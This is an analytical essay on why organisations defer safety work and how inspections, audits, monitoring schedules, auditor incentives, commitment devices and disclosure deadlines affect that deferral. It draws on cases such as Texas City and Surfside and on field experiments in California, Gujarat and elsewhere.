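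Half of Champlain Towers South, a 12-story apartment building in Surfside, Florida, collapsed on June 24, 2021, killing 98 people. In the usual account, an engineer had reported serious damage in 2018, the building was approaching the county's required 40-year recertification, and the condominium association put off expensive repairs for too long. Many of the owners lived in the building and faced the danger themselves, so the case fits poorly with the economic explanation that companies neglect safety because others bear the loss.

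The most thorough investigation, by the US government's standards and measurement institute (NIST, 2026), took almost five years and examined the technical causes. NIST concluded that the collapse began about three weeks before the building fell, when the concrete slab under the pool deck broke around two of the columns that held it up. The slab's safety margins had been too low since 1981. In some places, the design provided less than half the strength required by the building code of the time, and builders then placed the steel reinforcement too deep and too far apart. Planters that were not on the drawings added weight.

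Corrosion most likely used up the last of the building's safety margin. NIST found that the corrosion had been evident more than 25 years before the collapse. Timely repairs might therefore have kept the building standing in 2021, but they would not have corrected the original design. An inspector looking for rust and leaks could have approved the repaired deck without recalculating its strength.

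The association had carried out a major repair in 1996 and 1997. Workers patched the structure, laid a new waterproof membrane over the deck, and covered it with sand and paving stones. This made the overloaded slab heavier, and the leaks continued. The association had done this safety work on the false assumption that the structure underneath was sound. There is no sign that anyone knew of the design error, so nobody seems to have deferred correcting it.

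NIST investigated how the building failed, but not why the association delayed the repairs or what they would have cost. It has not yet published its final report, which will include recommendations for building codes. A judge approved a settlement of more than $1 billion for the victims (Carrier Management, 2025), and Florida later required associations to save money for structural repairs.

### The five cases compared

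| Case | Known beforehand | Cost of the work | Who waited, and why | Check beforehand | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City, 2005 | Eight serious incidents at the drum from 1994 to 2004; overdue safety actions in 2003 | $150,000 for a larger pipe in 2002; $400 million for a site-wide project in 1993 | Amoco and BP managers, mainly to save money | OSHA citation over similar equipment, withdrawn in 1994; BP's own audits | $21 million fine; a promise to remove such drums |
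| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Rust and acid on the lid in 2000; likely leaks in 2001 | An early shutdown, with no public figure in the dispute | FirstEnergy, citing cost and power supply; the NRC agreed | NRC target date and resident inspector | Restart only with NRC approval |
| Equifax, 2017 | More than 8,500 flaws with overdue patches in 2015 | No estimate in the Senate's findings | Equifax, which did not follow its own patching schedule | Internal audit, never repeated | Critical reports from both houses of Congress |
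| Champlain Towers South, 2021 | Corrosion by the mid-1990s; an engineer's report in 2018 | Outside NIST's investigation | The condominium association; NIST did not study its reasons | Recertification due at 40 years | Settlement above $1 billion; new rules on reserves |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Replacement of keys stopped in 2021 | No estimate in the Board's findings | Microsoft, after an outage | None that caught the old key | Security program; a link to executives' pay |

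Money was the main reason for waiting at Texas City and one of the reasons at Davis-Besse. At Microsoft, the main reason was fear of another outage. The evidence on Equifax shows that the company didn't follow its own rules, but not what its managers were thinking. No single explanation from economics or psychology explains all five cases.

The checks also failed in different ways. OSHA withdrew its demand, the NRC postponed its deadline, and Equifax never repeated its audit. Champlain Towers was not due for recertification until it was 40 years old, and by then its deck had been corroding for more than 25 years.

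### Hindsight and selection

Investigators choose these cases because something went wrong, so the cases alone can't show how dangerous deferral is, or even whether organizations that have accidents defer more than others. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 companies postpone important safety work, and that 2% of them have a serious accident in a given year, compared with 1% of the other 600. Investigators will then examine 14 accidents and find postponed work in 8 of them, or 57%. To interpret that figure, we need to know how many companies without accidents had also postponed work. If 57% of all companies had done so, deferral would have no connection with accidents. In the example, 392 companies postponed the work and had no accident, so investigators would not examine them.

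Verizon's data breach study found that large backlogs are common. Most of the organizations in it did not lose 145 million people's records, and many probably had backlogs that would look as damning as Equifax's if a Senate committee published them. According to SC Magazine's *Equifax neglected cybersecurity prior to breach, Senate report finds*, Equifax's chief executive told Congress that a breach does not prove that a company lacked an appropriate security program. That is logically correct, but the case against Equifax depends on the company's own 2015 audit, which was done before the breach and so did not rely on hindsight.

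In the five years before the Texas City explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the level transmitter's range in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. None of these startups ended in disaster. The report on Texas City also has a paragraph on BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, where operators overfilled a tower during a startup nine months after the explosion. The tower's level transmitter was faulty and its outlet was closed, and flames shot out of two furnaces.

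Knowing the outcome can also make a general warning sound like a prediction of the disaster. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan gave as a key risk that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The plan did not name a unit or a piece of equipment. Because 23 workers had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years, an average of one every 16 months, the warning amounted to little more than a forecast that deaths would continue at the same rate. In 2003 specialists had ranked the site's 80 greatest risks of a major accident, but the list included neither this unit nor any of the open drums, so a manager could have dealt with all 80 and still had the explosion.

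The residents of Champlain Towers had even less evidence of danger. Three weeks before the collapse, a gate by the pool deck jammed because one side had sunk by less than half an inch. Two weeks later it jammed again, and water began running down a column in the garage. People would take these for ordinary maintenance problems in any 40-year-old building by the sea. NIST's engineers could connect them to a breaking slab only after building full-size copies of parts of the structure and loading the copies until they failed.

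Investigators can reduce the effect of hindsight by relying on documents from before the accident and by considering how a warning would have looked to a manager among all the others she received that week. The CSB made much use of earlier documents but did less to consider the other warnings. Hindsight also affects readers of an accident report, because they know the outcome, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did.

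Evidence from places where no disaster had occurred is more useful. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's US refineries, and the CSB quotes its finding of material deficiencies in process safety at each of them. The Texas City explosion may have influenced the panel, but it could not have influenced BP's own auditors in London, who reviewed safety audits from 35 of the company's business units around the world in March 2004, a year before the explosion. They reported that leaders were paying too little attention to closing actions from earlier audits and that maintenance had fallen behind. Deferral was therefore common at BP well beyond Texas City. But all 35 units had been audited, so the review has no unaudited units for comparison.

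## Measured effects of inspections and audits

BP's 2004 review lacked a comparison with similar units that nobody had audited. Economists have found or created such comparisons among workplaces, banks, hospitals, cities and factories. In most of these comparisons, outside checks made operations safer or cleaner. The size of the effect depended on who employed the inspectors or auditors, whether people knew in advance when a visit would happen, and what happened to an organization that failed.

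### Random inspections in California

Inspectors often respond to accidents and complaints, so inspected workplaces tend to be more dangerous than others. Simply comparing the two groups is therefore misleading, because it makes inspections look useless. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector visits, which can make inspections look more effective than they are.

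Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards and 26% lower injury costs. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 18% for injuries and from about 8% to 51% for costs, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than the fact that inspections helped.

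The three economists counted claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, instead of using employers' injury logs. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspectors often order companies to keep fuller logs, which makes injuries seem to rise. After OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled.

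If injuries fell by 9.4% and costs by 26%, the average cost of an injury fell by about 18%. Inspections may therefore have prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones, although the confidence intervals are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance. Claims at these workplaces averaged $25,253 a year, so a 26% reduction saves about $6,600 a year. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the economists studied. They found no sign that inspections harmed the businesses, but their estimate for sales is consistent with anything from an 8% fall to a 9% rise.

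CLEAR, a US Labor Department service that grades research, rated this evidence as moderate. Cal/OSHA picked workplaces for inspection at random, but the economists didn't have the list it picked from, so they had to find matching workplaces themselves. Some of these may have been workplaces that Cal/OSHA picked but its inspectors decided to skip. Injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

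The comparison also leaves out anything employers do because they fear a visit. If the uninspected employers were making improvements for that reason, inspections prevent more injuries than the 9.4% suggests. Levine thinks inspected employers may have corrected violations, learned something from the inspector or become more alert. An inspection ended a deferral only if the employer corrected a problem it already knew about, and insurance claims can't show how often that happened.

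### Publicity, and banks without examiners

In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever it fined a company at least $40,000 for safety violations. According to Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*, the agency sent the releases to local media and trade publications. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to measure the effect of publicity. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the larger fine led to a press release.

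After OSHA issued a press release, other workplaces followed the safety rules better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Safety+Health reports that the effect reached nearby companies in the same industry. These companies acted before any inspector had found fault with them, and the California comparison could not detect that kind of improvement.

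Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. An American Economic Association article points out that the effect may therefore be weaker where unions have declined and local newspapers have closed. OSHA can't replace its inspectors with press releases, because each release reports what an inspector found.

Losing inspectors should also reveal their influence on companies they are not currently visiting. In the 1980s, a regional supervisor of savings and loans, American lenders that specialized in mortgages, moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in its supervision department refused to move and left. Most of the other 11 were junior administrators, and two field agents had to monitor almost 500 institutions.

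Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* that unsupervised lenders made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They were also more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent institutions.

The regulations were the same as in other districts, so the difference was in enforcement. In an earlier version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2017), Kandrac and Schlusche report that the additional risk-taking stopped after 250 examiners from other parts of the country arrived two years later for an intensive six-week review. A bad local economy is an unlikely explanation, because Kandrac and Schlusche found no such pattern at similar institutions with a different supervisor.

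The case shows that managers had limited risky lending because they expected examiners, and stopped limiting it when the examiners left, though making a risky loan is different from postponing a repair. Regulators who judge an inspection program only by the problems its inspectors find would miss this deterrent effect, and might cut the program because the inspectors find so little.

### Hospitals and cities under observation

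Some improvements last only while inspectors are present. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, surveys them without notice. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) studied patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals. It compared those admitted during a survey with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

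In survey weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted in survey weeks over five years. The confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.22 points, comes close to zero. Barnett and colleagues also shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times, and the real gap was larger than 99.5% of the gaps this produced. At major teaching hospitals, the gap was 0.38 points.

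Death rates returned to their usual level once the surveyors left. Anupam Jena called a survey "an enormous fire drill", according to Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017). Nobody knows exactly what the staff did differently. Patients stayed as long as usual, and infections with a common hospital bacterium were about as frequent. The researchers suspect doctors and nurses were paying closer attention, according to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*. Hospitals may also be more careful all year because a survey could come at any time, but comparing neighboring weeks can't detect that.

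When people know the date of a check, they can improve for that day alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in the air, but many of its monitoring sites measure them only every sixth day, on dates the EPA publishes a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to examine air pollution on the other five days. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so without deliberate action the air should be equally dirty on monitored and unmonitored days.

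Zou found 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekends and weekdays. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when its air had been good. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared wherever the EPA's partners retired a monitor that measured every sixth day. Evidence from the retired monitors also indicates that polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days, not moving them to other days.

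A county that exceeds the air pollution limit faces stricter permits for its factories and can lose federal highway money, so local officials have a motive to help reduce pollution. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on monitored days than on other days. A public warning can prompt many polluters to cut back at once, while one factory can do little to change a county's average.

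The EPA Office of Inspector General later looked for the same behavior in data from 2014 to 2020. Its report, *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), found that pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days near sites that measured every third day. The result for six-day sites was inconclusive. Of 423 intermittent monitors, 151 had significantly worse air when they were off, while chance alone would produce about 11 at the usual 5% significance threshold. But some sites had cleaner air when their monitors were off, and the office found no proof of malicious behavior at any particular site.

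They also found 4% more pollution on days when daily monitors were out of service. Zou's result for daily sites doesn't contradict this, because he compared days by their place in the six-day calendar, not by whether the monitor was working. Local agencies run the monitors and could switch them off when they expect bad air. An EPA analysis found that 79 of 1,343 particle monitors were off more often on highly polluted days. Breakdowns in extreme conditions could explain some of these. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) develops a test for deliberate shutdowns that uses the agencies' pollution warnings to infer when they expected bad air.

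Polluters can use live monitoring data, like a monitoring schedule, to decide when to cut emissions. In 2017 Texas gave a company readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes, and the company allegedly adjusted its emissions to keep the readings down. Oklahoma gave one of the company's other plants similar access, then withdrew it after receiving a complaint.

The benefits of an inspection lasted at least five years in California, about a week in the hospitals and a day near the air monitors. The kind of work involved probably explains much of the difference. Once an employer has put a guard on a dangerous machine, leaving it there takes no further effort. Close attention to patients takes effort every day, and a factory that runs below capacity loses sales every day. The rush that economic models predict just before a known audit date can therefore have lasting value if the job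 is a repair, but much less if it is routine monitoring, which people can stop as soon as the auditor leaves.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits at many of its dirtier plants since 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, samples its air and water, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although auditors need technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for false reports.

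Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, suspected a problem with the audits from their price alone. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking and analyzing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been doing all of that work.

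Working with the Board, the economists randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in one group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A common fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
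- Engineers from independent colleges returned without notice to check a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants that had hired their own auditors. The auditors had no warning that these checks might happen. The table compares the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements.

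| | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Dust readings just under the limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the plants overstated compliance by 29 percentage points, while assigned auditors overstated it by about 5. The hired auditors also tended to report dust readings just under the limit, which made a plant appear compliant but not suspiciously clean. They reported such readings even for some very clean plants, probably because inventing a number was cheaper than taking a sample.

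Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, these firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The difference therefore came from the system, not from some firms being more honest than others.

About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

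The Board's penalties help explain why the worst polluters were the ones that cleaned up. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, more than 70% of the Board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's utilities. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the figure was below 10%. An honest report therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to these penalties.

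The emissions result is less certain than the result on false reports because it depends partly on a few extremely high readings at plants that had hired their own auditors. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 standard deviations to 0.11, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings are genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

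The economists tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without rechecks, for example, would let an auditor keep the extra money and invent the readings as before. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, but warn that the effect might shrink if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

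In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and fixed fees across the state. The Board had also approved rechecks, but in 2019 its officials were still only reviewing the auditors' reports, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). A former official said the state had adopted only the practicable suggestions. The experiment can't show how well audits work without rechecks, though its designers' reasoning implies that they work less well.

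### Paper compliance

Gujarat's old audits produced certified teams, standard forms and annual reports, but little reliable information about pollution. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had described this pattern in 1977. They argued that organizations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, and then keep those procedures separate from daily work so that the two don't interfere. A company can reassure investors and regulators by appointing a safety officer and writing a safety manual, while factory workers carry on as before.

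Michael Power extended this criticism to auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors seldom have time to examine the work itself, so they examine the organization's system for controlling it. The organization responds by producing the records that auditors want to see. The audit gives everyone some comfort but may reveal little about the quality of the work, and preparing for it takes time away from the work. The engineer at Texas City who wrongly closed the review of relief valves created this kind of record.

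Pollution near the air monitors really did fall on monitoring days, whereas in Gujarat auditors reported compliance that was false even on the day they wrote it down. More frequent checks would help with polluters who clean up only on monitoring days, but would only have produced more false reports in Gujarat. Better incentives for auditors would help there, but would do little about a polluter who knows the schedule.

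Research on hospital accreditation partly supports both Power and his critics. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* describes a statistical evaluation that found no significant overall gain in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and a possible rise in deaths. In the US, deaths and readmissions after surgery were no different at accredited hospitals, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018). But in *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, 15 of the 24 studies of patient outcomes reported benefits, 5 did not, and none found overall harm.

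Counting studies in this way probably overstates the benefits of accreditation. Well-run hospitals may find it easier to meet the standards, and their patients would do better with or without a certificate. Journals also tend to prefer positive results. The survey-week study is more convincing because it compares each hospital with itself, and the chance timing of the visits makes other explanations unlikely. It shows that surveyors' presence can save lives, even if much of what they check is paperwork, but not that a certificate makes a hospital safer for the rest of the year.

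The Gujarat experiment also supports the case for imperfect audits. Assigned auditors still overstated compliance, yet the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. An audit can change behavior without being accurate about everything, as long as it is likely to expose the violations that carry the heaviest penalties. However, the experiment doesn't show whether the old audits were better than no audits, because every plant in it was subject to some kind of audit.

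### Choosing where and when to inspect

More inspections do not always raise compliance much. In a second experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with a regulator in India to double the rate of inspections at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly. The economists think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In their model, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

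Random visits worked better in California, perhaps because Cal/OSHA drew only from dangerous industries, which was already a form of targeting. Random visits also let a regulator learn about plants it doesn't already suspect, a benefit the Indian comparison leaves out. This matters because the economists found that the Indian regulator knew little about how much individual plants polluted.

A regulator can make some of its inspections random without giving up much of the pollution reduction it gets from targeting. Suppose it can make 100 visits a year, and that a targeted visit removes three tons of pollution and a random visit removes one. Sending inspectors only to suspected plants removes 300 tons. Making 20 of the visits at random removes 260 tons, which is 13% less, but then no plant can be sure it won't be inspected.

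Keeping inspection dates secret usually costs less than checking constantly. Zou cites 1993 EPA figures that put the annual cost of a particle monitor at about $41,000 if it runs daily and $21,000 if it runs every sixth day. Switching about 600 sites from six-day to daily measurement would therefore add $12 million a year. The Inspector General recommended a cheaper remedy, giving the monitoring calendar only to the state, local and tribal agencies that run the monitors and to their laboratories, and the EPA agreed. This keeps the dates from factories, but local governments also want to stay under the pollution limit, and Zou's evidence on air quality warnings suggests that some of them use the calendar to do so. The Inspector General's second recommendation, regular comparison with satellite data, deals with this better because local officials don't control the satellites.

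The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, and it supports taking the choice of auditor and control of the fee away from the company. A regulator or an industry fund could take over both while companies still pay, as they do under Gujarat's new rules. For complicated businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years, because learning how the company works is expensive. However, independent rechecks become more important the longer the auditor stays.

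Accurate reports also need to lead to consequences. If the Board in Gujarat had punished small violations more often, plants slightly over the limit would have had more reason to improve. Where a regulator can't impose heavy fines, Johnson's results suggest that publishing the findings can help. Illuminate's yearly assessments brought neither fines nor publicity.

### From common injuries to rare catastrophes

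Researchers can measure how inspections affect injuries, hospital deaths and pollution because these are common, but an explosion that kills 15 people is too rare to study in the same way. Suppose one company in 1,000 has a catastrophe each year, and inspections reduce that risk by 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 1.5 million inspected companies and 1.5 million uninspected ones for a year. Even if inspections cut the risk in half, they would need about 47,000 companies in each group. Levine and colleagues had fewer than 6,000 yearly observations in total.

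A fall in common injuries also does not necessarily mean a fall in catastrophic risk, as BP's executives assumed it did at Texas City. The larger fall in costs in California suggests an effect on serious injuries, but these were still injuries to individual workers at single-site companies.

Savings and loan failures are the closest of these cases to a rare, large loss. They are much less common than workplace injuries and do far more damage, and they rose when the examiners left. However, bank examiners have two advantages. Risky loans and thin capital appear in a lender's accounts long before it fails, and examiners know from many earlier failures what to look for. Inspectors of a new technology may have neither advantage. This applies to frontier AI, where the worst accidents that companies test for have never happened.

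The findings about auditors' incentives should carry over to rare dangers better than the estimates of how much harm inspections prevent. An auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient whether the danger is dirty water or an explosion, and an operator who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it in both cases. The auditor's reason may even be stronger with rare dangers, because a false report on a faulty valve will probably never come to light.

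Gujarat's rechecks would be harder to copy for rare accidents. An engineer can measure a plant's wastewater ten days after the auditor and see whether the two readings agree, but nobody can measure a 1-in-1,000 chance of an explosion. Rechecks have to cover conditions that affect that chance, such as whether a valve opens or an old account still works. Choosing those conditions requires a good understanding of how the accident could happen. If the list is incomplete, the company will have a reason to neglect whatever it omits, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured work predicts.

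Another way to test auditors is to create a fault on purpose and see whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman in which the person who hires the auditor secretly changes something at random. They didn't need to do this in Gujarat because pollution there varied enough by itself. If a plant has dangerous faults only once a year, auditors get few chances to show they would notice one. Harmless test faults, like those that would suit Rasmussen's approach, could provide many more. The test faults would have to resemble the real danger, and the auditors must not be able to tell which faults are tests.

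## Commitment devices and how well each has worked

Inspections change behavior mainly when an outsider can penalize the company for a bad result. A commitment device sets the penalty before anyone knows whether the work will fall behind. Some companies and people adopt these devices voluntarily, and governments impose others as a condition of running a mine or a reactor.

### What a device needs

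A commitment device needs a condition that outsiders can check, a penalty for backing out, and someone other than the committed party who can impose that penalty.

Suppose the manager who keeps postponing the accounts job leaves a deposit with the company's insurer, which keeps the money unless the accounts are secure by the end of next quarter. She agrees readily because she expects to have done the work by then anyway. When the quarter arrives, doing the work feels like a cost of 100. Waiting another quarter will cost 120 plus the deposit, but she gives future costs a weight of only 0.7. With a deposit of 25, waiting feels like 0.7 × 145 = 101.5, so she does the work. With a deposit of 15, waiting feels like 0.7 × 135 = 94.5, so she waits. She then loses the 15 and still has the work to do, so a deposit that is slightly too small leaves her worse off than no deposit.

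The insurer must also be able to tell whether she has kept her promise. It can check whether former employees' logins still work, but it would struggle to prove that security was not "adequate". If her boss holds the deposit instead, he may have the same reasons as she does to want it returned.

A voluntary commitment device helps only a manager who wants the work done. A company that bears only a tenth of the loss has no reason to put down a deposit, because waiting really is cheaper for it, so somebody has to make the deposit compulsory.

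### Deadlines that people set for themselves

The best-known evidence that deadlines reduce procrastination was a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, which *Psychological Science* retracted on September 2, 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). The paper reported that 60 people had three weeks to proofread three documents. It reported an average of 136 corrections for people with a deadline every week and 71 for people with only a final deadline. People who chose their own deadlines reportedly came in between.

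Days earlier, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) had concluded in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that somebody had tampered with the data or made them up. In the group with only a final deadline, 18 of the 20 people matched another participant exactly in the number of corrections they made on each document, and the matching participants' ID numbers were always ten apart. People who did well on one document did hardly any better than others on the next, although the tasks were nearly identical. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that the surviving records could not resolve them. Wertenbroch, who apparently never had access to the data, asked the journal to retract the paper.

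Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 participants and twice the pay. About nine in ten of those who could set binding deadlines did so, spreading them over the three weeks. But the three groups did not differ detectably in errors found, lateness or earnings. Even with weekly deadlines, participants handed in only 52% of the documents. An earlier run with 120 people had almost identical results.

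Other experiments found that deadlines failed to help. *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019) found that students wanted to set themselves deadlines, but setting them did not lead students to complete more tasks. In a 2011 experiment by Nicholas Burger, Gary Charness and John Lynham, students earned $95 if they studied for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60% of those who could spread the hours as they liked succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who had to meet a weekly minimum.

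*Wertenbroch Response to Data Colada Posts 138 139* maintains that people's demand for precommitment is well established, and the replication supports that. But this demand doesn't show that precommitment gets the work done. When a company publicly sets itself a deadline, as AI companies do in their safety pledges, outsiders learn that its managers want to look committed, or perhaps to be committed, but not much about whether they will finish. However, the late penalty in the replication was only $2 a day, so it does not rule out that a deadline with a heavy penalty would work.

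### Smokers' deposits

A device with money at stake did better. In the Philippines, bank employees approached smokers in the street and offered a random selection of them a savings account called CARES. Smokers who signed up deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money to those who passed and gave everyone else's to charity. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports that the average client deposited 550 pesos, about $11 and roughly a fifth of a month's income.

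Only 11% of the smokers who received the offer signed. Even so, smokers who received it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the six-month test than those in the control group. In surprise tests after a year, when no money was at stake, the gap was between 3.4 and 5.7 points, depending on what the economists assumed about people they could not test. Between 9% and 15% of the control group had quit by then.

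If the offer affected only the people who signed, a gain of 3 points across the whole group means a gain of about 27 points among signers, and the estimate of 5.7 points would mean that the contract made more than half of them quit. Only about a third of signers had passed at six months, so the lower estimates are easier to believe. The other two-thirds lost their deposits, much like the manager whose deposit was too small, and had paid in less on average than those who succeeded.

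Of the three economists, Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman sat on its research board. Later trials changed the design. Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021) let some smokers in Connecticut stake money they had earned in the program instead of their own savings (*Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*).

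A larger American trial confirmed that few people agree to put down a deposit. In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (2015), Scott Halpern and colleagues offered some smokers a reward for quitting and asked others to risk $150 of their own money. Of those offered the reward, 90% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those asked for a deposit. The rewards therefore produced more quitters overall, although the deposit seemed to work better among people who would have accepted either. If companies resemble smokers in this respect, few will join a voluntary scheme.

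### Disclosure deadlines for software flaws

Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for security flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It reports each flaw privately to the maker, which normally has 90 days to release a fix. If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the technical details, although it may allow 14 more days if a fix is about to come out. Anyone can see whether a fix exists, and the maker can't stop publication, which is embarrassing and may help attackers.

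For more than a decade before this policy, Google's researchers had let software makers choose the date. Google Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025) reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Of the 1,927 flaws it had counted since introducing the 14-day extension in February 2015, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero published the other 60, about 3%, without a fix. These are Google's own figures and have no comparison group. Software makers also had other reasons to speed up in those years, such as the growing number of attacks.

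Google Project Zero's public list of its 2026 reports, *Reporting Transparency*, includes 46 whose 90-day deadline had passed by November 3. Makers fixed 15 of these flaws in the first 30 days, 6 in the next 30 and 16 in the last 30. They fixed 3 more within two weeks after the deadline, and 6 remained open. The rise in the last 30 days looks like the last-minute rush in the economic models, but the sample is small, several reports went to the same companies, and some of those companies release fixes on a set schedule.

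Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Google had known about two of them since March 17, and they were 141 days past the deadline. Neither the threat of publication nor having the enforcer in the same company made Google fix the flaws quickly.

Project Zero also measures when a fix is released, but Willis (2025), writing for the team, points out that users are safe only once they have installed it. A chip designer may release a fix that a phone maker takes months to pass on. Only 11 of the 57 fixed flaws on the 2026 list have a date on which the first user's device was known to be protected. To put pressure on the companies that pass fixes on to users, the team now announces each flaw's existence, without the details, within about a week of reporting it.

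Researchers disagree about how much publishing a software flaw speeds up its fix. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, 2010) estimates that, at any given time, disclosure makes an unfixed flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to be fixed. A simple comparison of 2001 to 2003 data from the same research, plotted on the blog Shape of Code (2016), did not support the popular belief that publicity hurries companies. The two results can both be right, because the simple comparison mixes serious and minor flaws, and researchers may be more willing to publish the minor ones, which companies fix more slowly anyway. The 2010 estimate accounts for severity, but flaws were not published at random, so other differences between them could still affect it.

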